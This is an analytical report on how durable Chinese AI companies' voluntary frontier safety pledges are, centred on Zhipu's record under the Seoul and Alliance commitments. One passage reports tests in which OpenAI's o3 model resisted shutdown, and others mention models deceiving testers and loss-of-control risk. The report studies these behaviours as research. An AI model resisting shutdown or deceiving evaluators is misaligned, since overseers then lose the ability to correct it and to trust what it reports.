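# How durable are Chinese AI companies' voluntary frontier safety commitments?

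## What are these pledges, and who made them?

In May 2024 the Beijing company Zhipu AI and fifteen other organisations signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, usually called the Seoul Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul. In December 2024 seventeen Chinese firms, including Zhipu, signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (人工智能安全承诺), a domestic text from an industry alliance guided by a Chinese ministry. This text has no settled short name in English and is called the "Alliance Commitments" here. Both sets of commitments are voluntary, and neither includes a penalty for firms that break them.

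### The terms

The Seoul signatories' promises cover only frontier AI, which *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (UK and Republic of Korea governments, 2024) defines as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced ones. Read strictly, this definition excludes a developer whose best model trails the leaders by a few months. Zhipu can hardly claim that exemption now. Shen (2026) reported in *China's Zhipu AI sparks new 'DeepSeek moment' with cost-effective coding model* that the company's GLM-5.2 was the first Chinese model to rank in the global top three on a major benchmark.

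The promises are also mostly about severe risks, which the Seoul text does not list. The term generally means harm on a very large scale, such as help with biological or chemical weapons, major cyberattacks, or AI systems that escape their developers' control. Chinese specialists use much the same list. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* describes a risk framework that Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise working on AI safety, and Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote for developers in July 2025. The framework covers cyberoffence, biological and chemical risks, manipulation, and deception and self-replication by AI systems.

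A safety framework is a document in which a developer sets out how it will test for such risks, what level of risk it will not accept (the threshold), and what it will do if a model reaches that level. For example, a company might decide that a model able to give a novice real help in making a pathogen exceeds the threshold, and that it will not release such a model until it has safeguards that work. One way to assess a model against the threshold is red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers and try to make the model behave harmfully.

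Open weights change what a safety promise can achieve. A model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training, and if a developer publishes them, anyone can download the model, run it and retrain it. A company can block a customer of its online service or shut the service down, but it cannot recall or disable copies of a model on other people's machines. Zhipu acknowledged in August 2026 that it would have no control over how people modified its GLM-5.3 once the weights were public, as reported in Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Several of the leading Chinese developers publish weights, so the decision they make just before publication is especially important.

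### Seoul, May 2024

The first sixteen signatories included most of the leading Western developers at the time (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI), along with Cohere, IBM, Inflection AI, two organisations from the United Arab Emirates and two from South Korea. Each pledged to publish a safety framework before the next summit, due in France in early 2025. The UK government emphasised the signatories' geographic spread in its press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, and singled out Zhipu as the signatory from China. Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, supplied a statement on "the crucial responsibility of ensuring AI safety" but gave no detail of what the company would do to meet it.

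Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign. Singer (2025) wrote in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* that the organisers had approached other Chinese companies before the summit. He did not think their absence necessarily reflected a lack of interest, but he did not say what kept them away.

On 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened, the UK government added two more Chinese companies to its list, according to the regulatory news service MLex (2025). They were MiniMax, a start-up whose backers include Alibaba and Tencent, and 01.AI. The American companies Nvidia and Magic joined in the same update, which brought the total to twenty. The total was still twenty in September 2025, and none of China's big technology groups (Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, Huawei, Tencent) was on the list.

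### Zhipu

Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, has the longest record under these pledges, and most of the evidence concerns it. The company was founded in 2019 and developed alongside Tsinghua University in Beijing. A data-mining and knowledge-engineering group at Tsinghua released the first GLM ("General Language Model") in March 2021, according to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, and the company still has very close ties to the university. A much larger version, GLM-130B, followed in August 2022, and a chat model in March 2023. When Zhang Peng signed the Seoul text for Zhipu, its flagship model was GLM-4, then four months old. Zhipu's backers at the time included the Chinese technology companies Alibaba, Tencent, Meituan and Xiaomi, according to The Hindu's report on the signing.

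Zhipu has changed considerably since it made its pledge. It released GLM-5 in February 2026, GLM-5.2 in June and GLM-5.3 in August. On some benchmarks, GLM-5.3 outscored Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, then among the leading American models. According to Interconnects, Zhipu's annual revenue is reportedly $1 billion, much of it from installing models on customers' own machines, and benchmark scores now directly affect its share price. Delaying a release for safety testing therefore has a financial cost for Zhipu in 2026 that it would not have had when the company was a young start-up with a weaker model.

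Zhipu's latest model, GLM-5.4, came out on 23 November 2026 and can interpret images, according to TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026). Zhipu opened it that day to every subscriber of its coding service. API access, which lets other companies build the model into their own products, is to follow once a safety assessment is complete. The company also plans to publish the weights "responsibly" and says a considerably larger model will arrive soon, according to Yicai's *智谱：GLM-5.4向GLM Coding Plan全量用户开放* (2026).

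### The alliance and the ministry

The domestic pledge came from a group of closely linked institutions centred on the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). The pledge appeared in the name of the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA). The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under MIIT, provides AIIA's secretariat. CAICT also advises on policy, helps to set standards and tests models. Yu Xiaohui is both president of CAICT and secretary-general of AIIA.

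"Industry pledge" is therefore only partly accurate. CAICT says in its 2026 research report on AI safety governance, *人工智能安全治理研究报告*, that it drafted and issued the text through the alliance. The companies signed it. The Chinese term for this is *hangye zilü* (行业自律), industry self-discipline, and an association close to a regulator is usually behind such a pledge. These pledges can also precede regulation. In 2019 and 2020, alliance working groups led by CAICT officials made recommendations and produced an earlier self-discipline pledge, and Singer traces later Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes to that work. A company that remembered this in December 2024 had a reason to sign that had little to do with severe risk, because the text might be an early draft of the law.

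The China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) contains six commitments, covering topics from safety teams and red-teaming to data security and transparency. Singer thinks its drafters used the Seoul commitments as a model, based on the language the two documents share.

In February 2025, leading Chinese institutions used the Paris summit to launch another body, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes it as China's self-styled counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States and other countries. Most of those institutes are government offices, whereas CnAISDA is a network of existing institutions, including CAICT. Its official standing was unclear until July 2025, when Huo Fupeng, who runs a centre at China's economic planning agency, said publicly that its founders had acted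 "with the support of the government". Concordia AI considered this the first such confirmation by an official.

Huo was speaking at a session that CnAISDA organised at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework (the 2025 Framework), a revision of the Alliance Commitments, was launched at the same session on 26 July. The 2025 Framework keeps the first five commitments unchanged, rewrites the sixth to add the prevention of misuse in high-risk settings, and adds a seventh on international cooperation.

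In the opening lines of the December 2024 text, "we" means the companies that sign, but in the 2025 version it means the members of CnAISDA. CAICT launched the 2025 version with representatives of Tsinghua, Shanghai AI Laboratory and another state research institute, and Secrss, a Chinese security news site, reprinted it in full with CAICT's announcement. The commitments themselves are still about what happens inside an enterprise, yet it is not clear whether each company has separately signed the new wording. In January 2026, CAICT was still counting signatories under the old title and had reached 22.

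### The signatories

The English translation of the first list uses companies' legal names, some of which are hard to recognise. Beijing DeepQuest is DeepSeek, whose R1 model made headlines worldwide in January 2025. Shanghai Xiyu is MiniMax. Beijing Volcano Engine is the cloud business of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, so the list names a subsidiary rather than the group. The table covers every Chinese signatory of either text up to January 2026.

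| Company (legal name in the list, where it differs) | Known for | Seoul Commitments | Alliance Commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu (Beijing Zhipu Huazhang) | GLM models | May 2024 | December 2024 |
| MiniMax (Shanghai Xiyu) | Language and video models | February 2025 | December 2024 |
| 01.AI (Beijing Zero One Everything) | Yi models | February 2025 | December 2024 |
| DeepSeek (Beijing DeepQuest) | DeepSeek models | No | December 2024 |
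| Alibaba | E-commerce, cloud, Qwen models | No | December 2024 |
| Baidu | Search, Ernie models | No | December 2024 |
| ByteDance (Beijing Volcano Engine) | TikTok, Doubao models | No | December 2024 |
| Tencent | WeChat, Hunyuan models | No | December 2024 |
| Huawei | Telecoms equipment, chips | No | December 2024 |
| Ant Group | Payments | No | December 2024 |
| iFlytek | Speech recognition | No | December 2024 |
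| SenseTime | Computer vision | No | December 2024 |
| Megvii | Computer vision | No | December 2024 |
| 4Paradigm (Fourth Paradigm) | AI software for business | No | December 2024 |
| 360 Security | Security software | No | December 2024 |
| China Telecom (its AI subsidiary) | State-owned telecoms | No | December 2024 |
| China Mobile | State-owned telecoms | No | December 2024 |
| Honor | Phones | No | By July 2025 |
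| Vivo | Phones | No | By July 2025 |
| Sangfor | Network security, cloud | No | By July 2025 |
| Qi An-Xin | Cybersecurity | No | By July 2025 |
| ZTE | Telecoms equipment | No | By July 2025 |

All three Chinese companies on the Seoul list are also on the domestic one. The other 19 of the 22 domestic signatories are not on the Seoul list. Five companies joined the domestic pledge later, raising the total from 17 to 22. Concordia AI identified them from a website that CAICT and the alliance set up. They make phones, network equipment and security products, and none is known mainly for training large models, so their joining did little to extend the pledge among frontier developers.

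Sources disagree about DeepSeek's status. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes it as conspicuously absent from the second round of commitments in July 2025. But Concordia AI describes the five newcomers as joining the original seventeen, which included DeepSeek, and CAICT's later total of 22 is correct only if all seventeen are still counted. DeepSeek probably remains a signatory of the December 2024 text, whether or not it took part in the relaunch.

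Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models and is one of Zhipu's closest rivals, is on neither list. The start-up StepFun is also absent from both, although its co-founder Zhu Yibo personally signed the Shanghai Consensus, a July 2025 statement in which Chinese and foreign scientists called for red lines on AI behaviour. Some of China's strongest developers have therefore signed neither pledge, and any difference between their conduct and that of the signatories is a clue to the pledges' effect.

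### Two questions

It is hard to tell from outside whether the pledges constrain the companies now. A firm may test its models because it promised to, because a regulator insists, or because customers will not buy a model that embarrasses them. The early signs were poor. In 2025 AI Frontiers judged that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them.

The other question is whether Zhipu's promise would still mean anything if the Chinese state took over the direction of the most advanced work, which may never happen. Officials, not companies, would then set the goals and decide what to train and release, but Zhipu's promise is only about its own decisions. Few people have written on this directly, and any answer has to rest partly on inference from how the texts assign responsibility and how the state already deals with these firms. Both questions are about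 durability, meaning whether a company, or whoever comes to decide in its place, keeps doing what the company promised once that goes against its interests.

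## What exactly did the companies promise?

The main difference between the two pledges is that the Seoul signatories promised not to develop or release a model if they cannot keep its risk below a limit they have chosen themselves. The Alliance Commitments contain no such promise. They go further than the Seoul text on data, infrastructure and open-source release, but a company could find in testing that its model was dangerous, release it anyway and still argue that it had kept all six commitments.

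### The Seoul text

The UK and Republic of Korea governments announced eight numbered commitments, of which the first four are the most important. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) credits Holden Karnofsky, who writes on AI risk, with formalising the general pattern as "if-then commitments", which require certain safeguards to be in place if a model has a certain dangerous capability.

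Under commitment I, companies assess the risks of their frontier models before release. They also do so before and during training, but only "as appropriate". They have to consider what the model can do, the setting in which people will use it, and how well the safeguards work.

Under Commitment II, each company sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and monitors how close its models are to them. It may define the thresholds by capability, estimated risk or in some other way, but it must explain its choice and give specific examples of intolerable situations. It should also be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold. Companies take advice on thresholds from "trusted actors", including their home governments as appropriate. Zhipu's home government is China's, because the company has its headquarters there.

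In Commitment III, companies promise to explain how they will keep risk within their thresholds, for example by changing the model's behaviour or protecting unreleased weights from theft. In Commitment IV, they promise to set out the process they intend to follow if a model's risk reaches a threshold, and to continue development and release only if they judge that the remaining risk would stay below it. If no safeguard can achieve that, they promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

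This promise is strong, but the company both sets the threshold and judges whether its model has crossed it. A company with a very high threshold could keep its word without ever delaying a release. A company with no threshold would never trigger the promise to stop, although it would already have broken commitment II. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, quoted in the UK government's press release, welcomed the companies' commitment to halt dangerous models until they could make them safe, and added that regulation would have to accompany it.

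The other four commitments are looser. Companies promise to keep investing in this work (V) and to assign people and resources to it (VI). They also promise to be public about how they carry out the commitments, except where that would increase risk or reveal too much commercial information, and they should share fuller details with trusted actors such as their home governments (VII). The last commitment is to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing their models and their adherence to the framework (VIII), which a company could satisfy by explaining that no outsiders take part.

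In a separate paragraph, the signatories also promise to follow current good practice, including internal and external red-teaming for severe and novel threats, protection against insiders who might steal weights, and incentives for outsiders to report vulnerabilities.

The only promise with a deadline was to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit. Zhipu had nearly nine months to do this, while MiniMax and 01.AI had three days. According to Zhang and colleagues, none of the three had published a framework by 2026.

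A company could also argue that the text allows it to drop the stop promise, as long as it announces the change publicly and gives reasons. Under those conditions, the companies' approaches "may evolve in the future". The clause covers the approaches "detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", and the stop promise is in paragraph IV. The natural reading, though, is that a company may revise its thresholds as the science improves.

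### The Alliance text

The six Alliance Commitments read more like a checklist for a company's security department. The English version is *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024), in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents. CAICT published the 2025 Framework in Chinese and English. Its first five commitments are the same as the Alliance's, so the Chinese text helps where the English is vague.

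Commitment I covers organisation. Each company promises to name a person responsible for safety, set up a specialist team, define "realistic safety risk baselines" and take appropriate safety measures for open-source projects. It also promises to manage risk throughout development and deployment, and to set procedures for identifying and responding to risks.

Commitment II is to red-team models before releasing or updating them. For large models, companies give priority to testing general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law, where an unreliable model could harm customers. The list does not include cyberattacks or biological weapons, so a company could test thoroughly by this standard without checking for either.

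Commitments III and IV are the most concrete. Companies promise to protect data by checking for poisoned training data (material planted to corrupt the model), encrypting operational data, controlling access to it and stopping the model from leaking private information. They also promise to protect infrastructure by monitoring their hardware and software, running regular penetration tests, in which testers try to break in, and preparing an emergency plan with assigned responsibilities.

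Commitment V is to be transparent about safety measures and each model's capabilities, limitations and potential risks. Companies can tell the public about those risks in model documentation or service agreements. Commitment VI is to research frontier safety, including "uncontrollable elements" in agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) and in embodied AI such as robots.

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". The translation of the 2024 text mostly uses "safety", and that of the 2025 text usually uses "security and safety". A company can therefore do much of what it promised through ordinary cybersecurity work that it would probably need anyway.

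### The two texts compared

| | Seoul Commitments | Alliance Commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Frontier AI only | AI models in general, with priorities for testing large ones |
| Testing | Risk assessment before release, and earlier "as appropriate"; red-teaming for severe threats | Red-teaming before release or update |
| Limit on risk | Thresholds for intolerable risk, with reasons and examples | "Realistic" risk baselines |
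| If risk exceeds the limit | Reduce it; if that fails, do not develop or deploy | Follow the company's own procedures; no promise to stop |
| Data and infrastructure | Protection for proprietary and unreleased weights | Data checks, encryption, access control, penetration tests, emergency plan |
| Open-source release | No specific promise | "Appropriate" safety measures |
| How precisely | Detailed on what a threshold must include, but each company sets the level | Detailed on security, vague on limits |
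| By when | Safety framework by February 2025; no other date | No date |
| To whom | The public, with fuller details for trusted actors, including the home government | The public and "all stakeholders" |
| What follows a breach | No penalty and no designated inspector | No penalty; CAICT plans follow-up through disclosure and testing |

Singer found the similarities more striking than the differences. Both groups of companies promised red-teaming, openness about their models' capabilities and limits, internal safety structures, research on risks, and the use of AI to help with global problems. He saw a familiar pattern in which China launches a domestic version of an international initiative, in the Communist Party's vocabulary, before joining the international one. In 2023, for instance, China announced its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the Bletchley Declaration,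 the statement on AI risk from the first summit in this series.

He probably overstated the similarity, though, when he wrote that both texts promise transparency to governments as well as the public, and red-teaming to identify severe threats. The Alliance text mentions neither governments nor severe threats. The two texts describe similar procedures but differ greatly on which dangers those procedures are meant to address.

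Singer noted that the largest gap between the two texts is the Alliance text's lack of red lines. The Seoul text centers on red lines and what companies do when a model reaches them. He suggested that the Chinese government was still worried about the effects of a pandemic-era crackdown on technology companies and wanted to show that it welcomed AI, so red lines might have looked too restrictive.

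### Why the missing stop promise matters

Without a stop promise, the pledge requires a company to do safety work such as testing, but not to act on a bad result in any particular way. A red-teaming exercise takes some staff and a few weeks, whereas a company that cancels a flagship model could lose its place in the market. The Seoul stop promise is therefore the hardest one in either text to keep, and the best indicator of durability.

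The omission was probably deliberate. In December 2024, the same month as the pledge, CAICT published a long report on AI risk governance that correctly summarised the Seoul Commitments, including the thresholds and the promise to pause development and deployment when the risk is too great. The report also advised companies to consider postponing or cancelling deployment first if a high-priority risk would have a large impact and they cannot soon reduce it. After taking safeguards, companies should compare the remaining risk with the level they have decided to accept, and use that comparison to decide whether the system is ready for a given use. This advice is close to Seoul's commitment IV, but it covers only deployment, not development.

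So CAICT recommended delay or cancellation to companies in a report but left it out of the pledge it drafted for them. That fits Singer's explanation, since a technical report sends a weaker political signal than a public promise by the country's leading AI companies. The seventeen signatories also included telecoms operators and computer-vision firms, so CAICT may also have left it out because everyone had to agree to the text, including companies with no frontier model to stop.

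In its January 2026 report, CAICT said the Seoul signatories had promised to complete specified tests before release, but it left out the thresholds and the pause.

### What a "realistic" baseline is

In the phrase "realistic safety risk baselines", the Chinese for "realistic" is *fuhe shiji xuqiu de* (符合实际需求的), which means "that fit actual needs". This is more about relevance, while the English sounds more like permission to aim low. The Chinese doesn't specify whose needs count, so a company could mean the public's need for protection from a dangerous model or its own need to release a product on schedule.

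A baseline could in principle work just like a Seoul threshold. A company could adopt the baseline "we do not release models that give novices real help with a cyberattack", and the procedures it promises for responding to risks could include cancelling the release. But a company has to explain a Seoul threshold, illustrate it and make it possible to assess whether a model has crossed it. It doesn't have to do any of this for an Alliance baseline, and it doesn't have to publish the baseline.

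In the December 2024 report, CAICT advised companies to adjust their acceptable level of risk flexibly, according to the available technology, their own abilities and resources, the setting, the law and the level of economic development. Much of this is ordinary risk management, and CAICT was right that nobody can remove every risk. For severe risks, however, a limit that depends on a company's resources is a poor safeguard, because the company may loosen it when short of money or behind its rivals.

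By January 2026, CAICT was distinguishing between everyday compliance and frontier risk. Its example of compliance was Alibaba, which has set out requirements on personal information, content, model security and intellectual property. For frontier risk, it wanted companies to define criteria for how much risk they would accept. CAICT evidently understands what a firm threshold looks like, but it illustrated one with an American company's policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which it described as allowing the release only of models with medium risk or lower.

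### Where the Alliance text asks for more

The Alliance text is stronger on the security of ordinary AI services. The Seoul text has nothing specific on poisoned training data, customers' uploaded files or emergency plans for infrastructure. A bank that buys an AI system from one of these companies may find the Alliance Commitments more useful than a threshold for biological weapons.

The Seoul commitments include protecting *unreleased* weights, which makes sense for a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic that keeps its best models on its own servers. For a company that plans to publish its weights, that protection ends on the day of release. Commitments I and IV still apply, because publishing weights is a way of deploying a model, but no Seoul commitment deals specifically with open-source release. The Alliance text does, and Singer pointed out that Chinese models are especially competitive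 in open source.

The Chinese wording is again a little more specific than the English. Companies promise to take *corresponding* safety measures *when* they open-source a model (开源时采取相应的安全措施), which ties the duty to the moment of release. "Corresponding" suggests that a more dangerous model needs stronger measures. But the text contains no examples and does not cover cases where no measure would be strong enough.

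### What changed in July 2025

Commitment VI, as revised in the 2025 Framework, adds a promise to study how people might misuse AI in frontier fields and to prevent misuse in "high-risk scenarios". Zhang and colleagues call this a possible reference to preventing catastrophic misuse. That reading is uncertain because the Framework does not define high-risk scenarios, which could mean attacks on power stations or fraud with faked videos.

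Under the new commitment VII, companies promise to take part in international discussions on AI safety, share their experience of identifying and managing risks, and help close the gap in AI skills between countries. The commitment does not limit what a company may build or release.

The revision also removed the 2024 promise to assess bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements" in agents and embodied AI. Neither the Chinese nor the English text of the Framework mentions agents or loss of control. In its announcement, CAICT described the additions but did not mention the removal.

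CAICT is still concerned about loss of control, which its January 2026 report discusses at some length. The report cites tests by the research group Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model resisted being shut down in 7 runs out of 100, and it recommends ways to detect models that deceive their testers. But the companies' public promise on loss of control disappeared just as agents were becoming a major product. The practical loss is small, because in 2024 the companies had promised only to do research on the problem.

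Zhang and colleagues write that the five newcomers signed this updated text, although CAICT still counts them under the 2024 title.

### A worked example

Suppose a Chinese company has signed both pledges and plans to publish the weights of its new model in two weeks. The model is among the best in the world, so it counts as frontier AI. As a last check, the company asks forty volunteers with no security training to break into a practice network. Two of the twenty who may use only a search engine succeed, compared with twelve of the twenty who also have the model. The model therefore gives novices substantial help with cyberattacks.

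The numbers are invented, but CAICT has raised the same concern about real models. According to Zhang and colleagues, it reported tests of fifteen code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family in November 2025. It rated two of them high-risk and was concerned, among other things, about how often non-professionals succeeded in producing complete attack code.

The company's first idea is to train the model to refuse requests for help with attacks. This may work on the company's own servers, where staff can also watch for suspicious use, but anyone who downloads the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing.

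Under the Seoul Commitments, the next step depends on the company's threshold. If its safety framework treats substantial help to novice attackers as intolerable, the company must look for safeguards that would bring the risk below that threshold even after the weights are public. If it finds none, it must not publish them. It may still be able to offer the model through its own service if it judges that monitoring and blocking keep the risk low enough there. It must withhold the model altogether only if that fails too. In most cases, then, the promise to stop would prevent this company from releasing the weights but would still let it offer the model as a service.

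If the company had set its threshold higher, for instance at attacks that shut down a national power grid, it could publish the weights on schedule and keep its promise. If it had never set a threshold, it would have broken commitment II, but it could argue that it hadn't broken commitment IV because it had no threshold to stay below.

The company has already done more than the 2024 Alliance Commitments require, since cyberattacks are not among their testing priorities. Under the commitments, it must now follow its own risk procedures, take "appropriate" measures for the open-source release and inform the public of potential risks. It could train the model to refuse, add a warning to the documentation and still publish the weights on the planned day. A critic could reasonably argue that measures a stranger can remove are not "appropriate" for a model like this one, but the company is free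 to reject that reading.

The critic has a better argument under the 2025 Framework, because a company that publishes a model it knows will help novice attackers can hardly claim to be preventing misuse in high-risk scenarios. But the company could say that its refusal training counts as prevention, and the Framework sets no standard for how well prevention has to work.

The pledges also differ on whom the company should tell. Under Seoul's commitment VII, if details are too sensitive to publish, the company should share them with trusted actors, including the Chinese government, as appropriate. Neither version of the domestic pledge, which a ministry's research institute drafted, commits companies to reporting such a result to the authorities.

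## Has Zhipu kept its Seoul promise?

Zhipu has broken the only Seoul promise that had a deadline, which was to publish a safety framework by February 2025. In the spring of 2026 it told the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, that it had no official framework. It does not appear to have published one since, so as of December 2026 it is about 22 months late.

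Zhipu's record on the other commitments is harder to judge. Most of the evidence comes from surveys that the company filled in for the institute, and some of its answers contradict each other.

### Did Zhipu ever publish a framework?

In late 2025, sources seemed to disagree about whether Zhipu had kept its promise. Zhang and colleagues found that none of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework. But the Future of Life Institute, while preparing its December ranking of AI companies, recorded Zhipu's framework as published, with implementation in progress.

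The institute almost certainly took this from Zhipu itself. Before grading companies, it sends them a survey that asks the Seoul signatories to choose the status of their framework from four options. Zhipu chose "Published & Implementation in progress" in the answers that the Future of Life Institute (2025) released in July, and again in the autumn survey printed with the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). The institute's own entry uses nearly the same words and doesn't link to any document. For Google DeepMind and Meta, which had not answered this question, the institute wrote that a framework was public but that the extent of its implementation was unclear. So it seems to have accepted companies' answers when it had them and done its own research otherwise.

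Even then the institute advised Zhipu to publicise its "full safety framework", which would have been odd advice if anyone could already read it.

In the next survey, published in July 2026 with the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Zhipu changed its answer to "No official Safety Framework published (yet)", and the institute changed its own entry to match. The later answer is much more credible because it goes against Zhipu's interest and agrees with what Zhang and colleagues found independently. There is no sign that Zhipu published a framework in 2025 and then withdrew it.

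We can only guess why Zhipu gave the earlier answer. The survey had no option for an unpublished framework, so someone at Zhipu with an internal document in mind may have picked the closest option. Zhipu may also have been thinking of the domestic pledge, whose July 2025 version has "Framework" in its English title, but it first gave this answer before that version came out.

Zhipu's stock market listing may have contributed to its change of answer. The company listed in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026, between its second and third surveys, according to CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A listed company has more to lose from a public statement that turns out to be false. This is only a possibility, and Zhipu has not explained the change.

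### A year of survey answers

Zhipu deserves some credit for answering the survey. In July 2025 it was one of three companies, out of seven, that returned it (Future of Life Institute, 2025), and in 2026 it was the only Chinese company to do so. Zhipu answered three times in about a year, so its answers can be compared.

| Question | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status of safety framework | Published, implementation in progress | Published, implementation in progress | None published |
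| Plan to keep AGI safe and controllable | Yes, internal | No, but working on it | Yes, internal |
| Technical safety staff | Confidential | 20 to 30 | 10 or more |
| Tests that train the model for dangerous tasks | "Comprehensive": biological, chemical, cyber, persuasion, political | "Comprehensive", but with only deception and autonomy ticked | "Partial": deception and autonomy |
| Written duty to tell a regulator if a model is too dangerous to release | Yes | Yes | Yes |
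| Emergency measures in place, out of five | Four | Five | Five |

In July 2025 Zhipu said it had an internal plan for controlling artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities. It preferred not to release the plan because its models had not reached that level. A few months later it said it was still working on a plan. In 2026 it again said it had an internal plan, but was keeping it private because the field was changing quickly and much remained uncertain.

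The staff numbers are not quite comparable, so Zhipu may not have cut anyone. The figure of 20 to 30 covered three teams, including the one that does post-training (the later stages of training, which shape how a model behaves), while the 2026 figure is for a "Safety Center" that works on immediate product safety. Still, about ten engineers is a small group for a company that CAISI says was worth $7 billion when it listed.

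The answers about dangerous tasks are the most worrying. They concern tests in which the developer trains a copy of the model to be good at something harmful, such as planning a cyberattack, to find out what a determined misuser could get from it. These tests are especially relevant to a company that publishes weights. In July 2025 Zhipu said it had tested in five areas, including biological, chemical and cyber risks. By 2026 the only tests it claimed were for deception and autonomous behaviour.

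If both answers are accurate, Zhipu tested for fewer kinds of misuse in 2026 than a year earlier, although its models had become much stronger. Zhipu may instead have exaggerated in its first answer. The December survey suggests this, because "comprehensive" meant at least three areas and Zhipu ticked one. Or different employees may have filled in the form each time and understood the question differently. A published framework or test report would resolve the question.

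### The eight commitments

Under commitment I, Zhipu has to assess severe risks before it releases a frontier model. It has consistently told the institute that it releases the same model version that went through its final safety tests. That is somewhat reassuring, because a company can test one version and then release a more capable one. But the institute's reviewers found little or nothing of substance to assess in the risk testing of Zhipu and several other companies.

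Zhipu's outside testing may have become weaker. In late 2025 Zhipu said that CAICT had tested GLM-4.6 before release for "general safety issues", which may not include severe risks. It also said that outside testers could publish their findings after release without its approval, which was more generous than the terms OpenAI described for its own pre-release tests. In 2026 Zhipu said it had commissioned no independent outside tests before release.

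The 2026 survey still listed GLM-4.6 as Zhipu's frontier model, although the institute's grading sheets were about GLM-5. If Zhipu was answering about GLM-4.6, it contradicted what it had said a few months before. But it was probably answering about GLM-5, because the question was about each company's most capable current model, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind both answered for models newer than the ones listed. If so, Zhipu released a stronger model with less outside scrutiny.

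The American government did test a later model, GLM-5.2, but too late for any finding to stop its release. CAISI (2026) completed its assessment on 8 July, 22 days after Zhipu published the weights. It concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when it was released.

The staggered release of GLM-5.4 in November 2026 is a little more encouraging, since API access had to wait for a safety assessment, though subscribers to the coding service did not. Zhipu may have done an earlier assessment before giving them access. If it didn't, it deployed the model before assessing it, and commitment I requires the opposite order.

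Commitments II and IV are about thresholds and about stopping when a model crosses one. Zhipu has published no framework, so it has broken the part of commitment II that requires it to explain its thresholds with reasons and examples. But in all three surveys it said that it has a written policy of telling a regulator when tests show that a model exceeds its "unacceptable-risk" threshold, which the survey defines as a level of risk that bars deployment under the company's own framework. Either Zhipu has set such a threshold and kept it private, or nothing can trigger the policy.

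If the policy is real, it goes further than OpenAI's practice on this one point. OpenAI told the institute in 2025 and 2026 that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body.

There is no way to tell whether Zhipu has kept commitment IV, the promise to stop. Zhipu released GLM-5, GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.4 within ten months. All four may have been comfortably below any sensible threshold, or one may have been above it. Outsiders cannot check without knowing the threshold, and Zhipu's own staff can check only if one exists.

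Commitment III requires safeguards that keep risk within the threshold, and Zhipu has done real but limited work on these. Its safety team tries to stop users from tricking models into harmful answers and builds filters that detect dangerous requests. Zhipu says it can roll a model back to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours, or quickly restrict what a model can do. It also reports an emergency plan with a named commander, round-the-clock staff and a 24-hour line to government agencies, and says it has held at least one live drill since its first survey. The institute's reviewers gave it credit for this.

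These safeguards protect only the service that Zhipu runs, not the copies of GLM-5.2 that people have downloaded since June. When a developer publishes weights, the safeguards that matter are those in place before release, and Zhipu has disclosed least about those.

Zhipu seems to have kept commitments V and VI, on investment and staff, at least minimally. It has a safety team, and the reviewers found "some proactive safety research built into products". But commitment VI also covers internal accountability, and the institute found neither a clear governance structure nor a channel for employees to report safety concerns.

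On transparency (VII), Zhipu has told the public more than its Chinese rivals, mostly by filling in the surveys. The same commitment allows it to share information privately with the Chinese government, but what it shares is unknown.

Of its Seoul commitments, Zhipu has the best claim to have kept VIII, on explaining any outside role in assessments, because it has explained that no outsiders take part.

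### What the institute's grades add

The institute publishes its index about twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, its staff gathered public documents and survey answers up to 3 June and arranged them under 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts then gave nine companies letter grades in the domains the experts knew best, deciding for themselves how much each indicator should count. The institute converted the grades to numbers, from 4 for an A to 0 for an F, then averaged them within each domain and across the domains.

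Zhipu scored 1.12, a D, in December 2025 and 0.88, a D-, in July 2026. It came fifth both times, and in July it was the highest-ranked Chinese company, 0.01 points ahead of Alibaba. The highest-scoring company, Anthropic, got only a C+.

| Domain | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | D+ | F |
| Current harms | D | C- |
| Safety frameworks | D- | D- |
| Existential safety | F | F |
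| Governance and accountability | D | F |
| Information sharing | C- | D |

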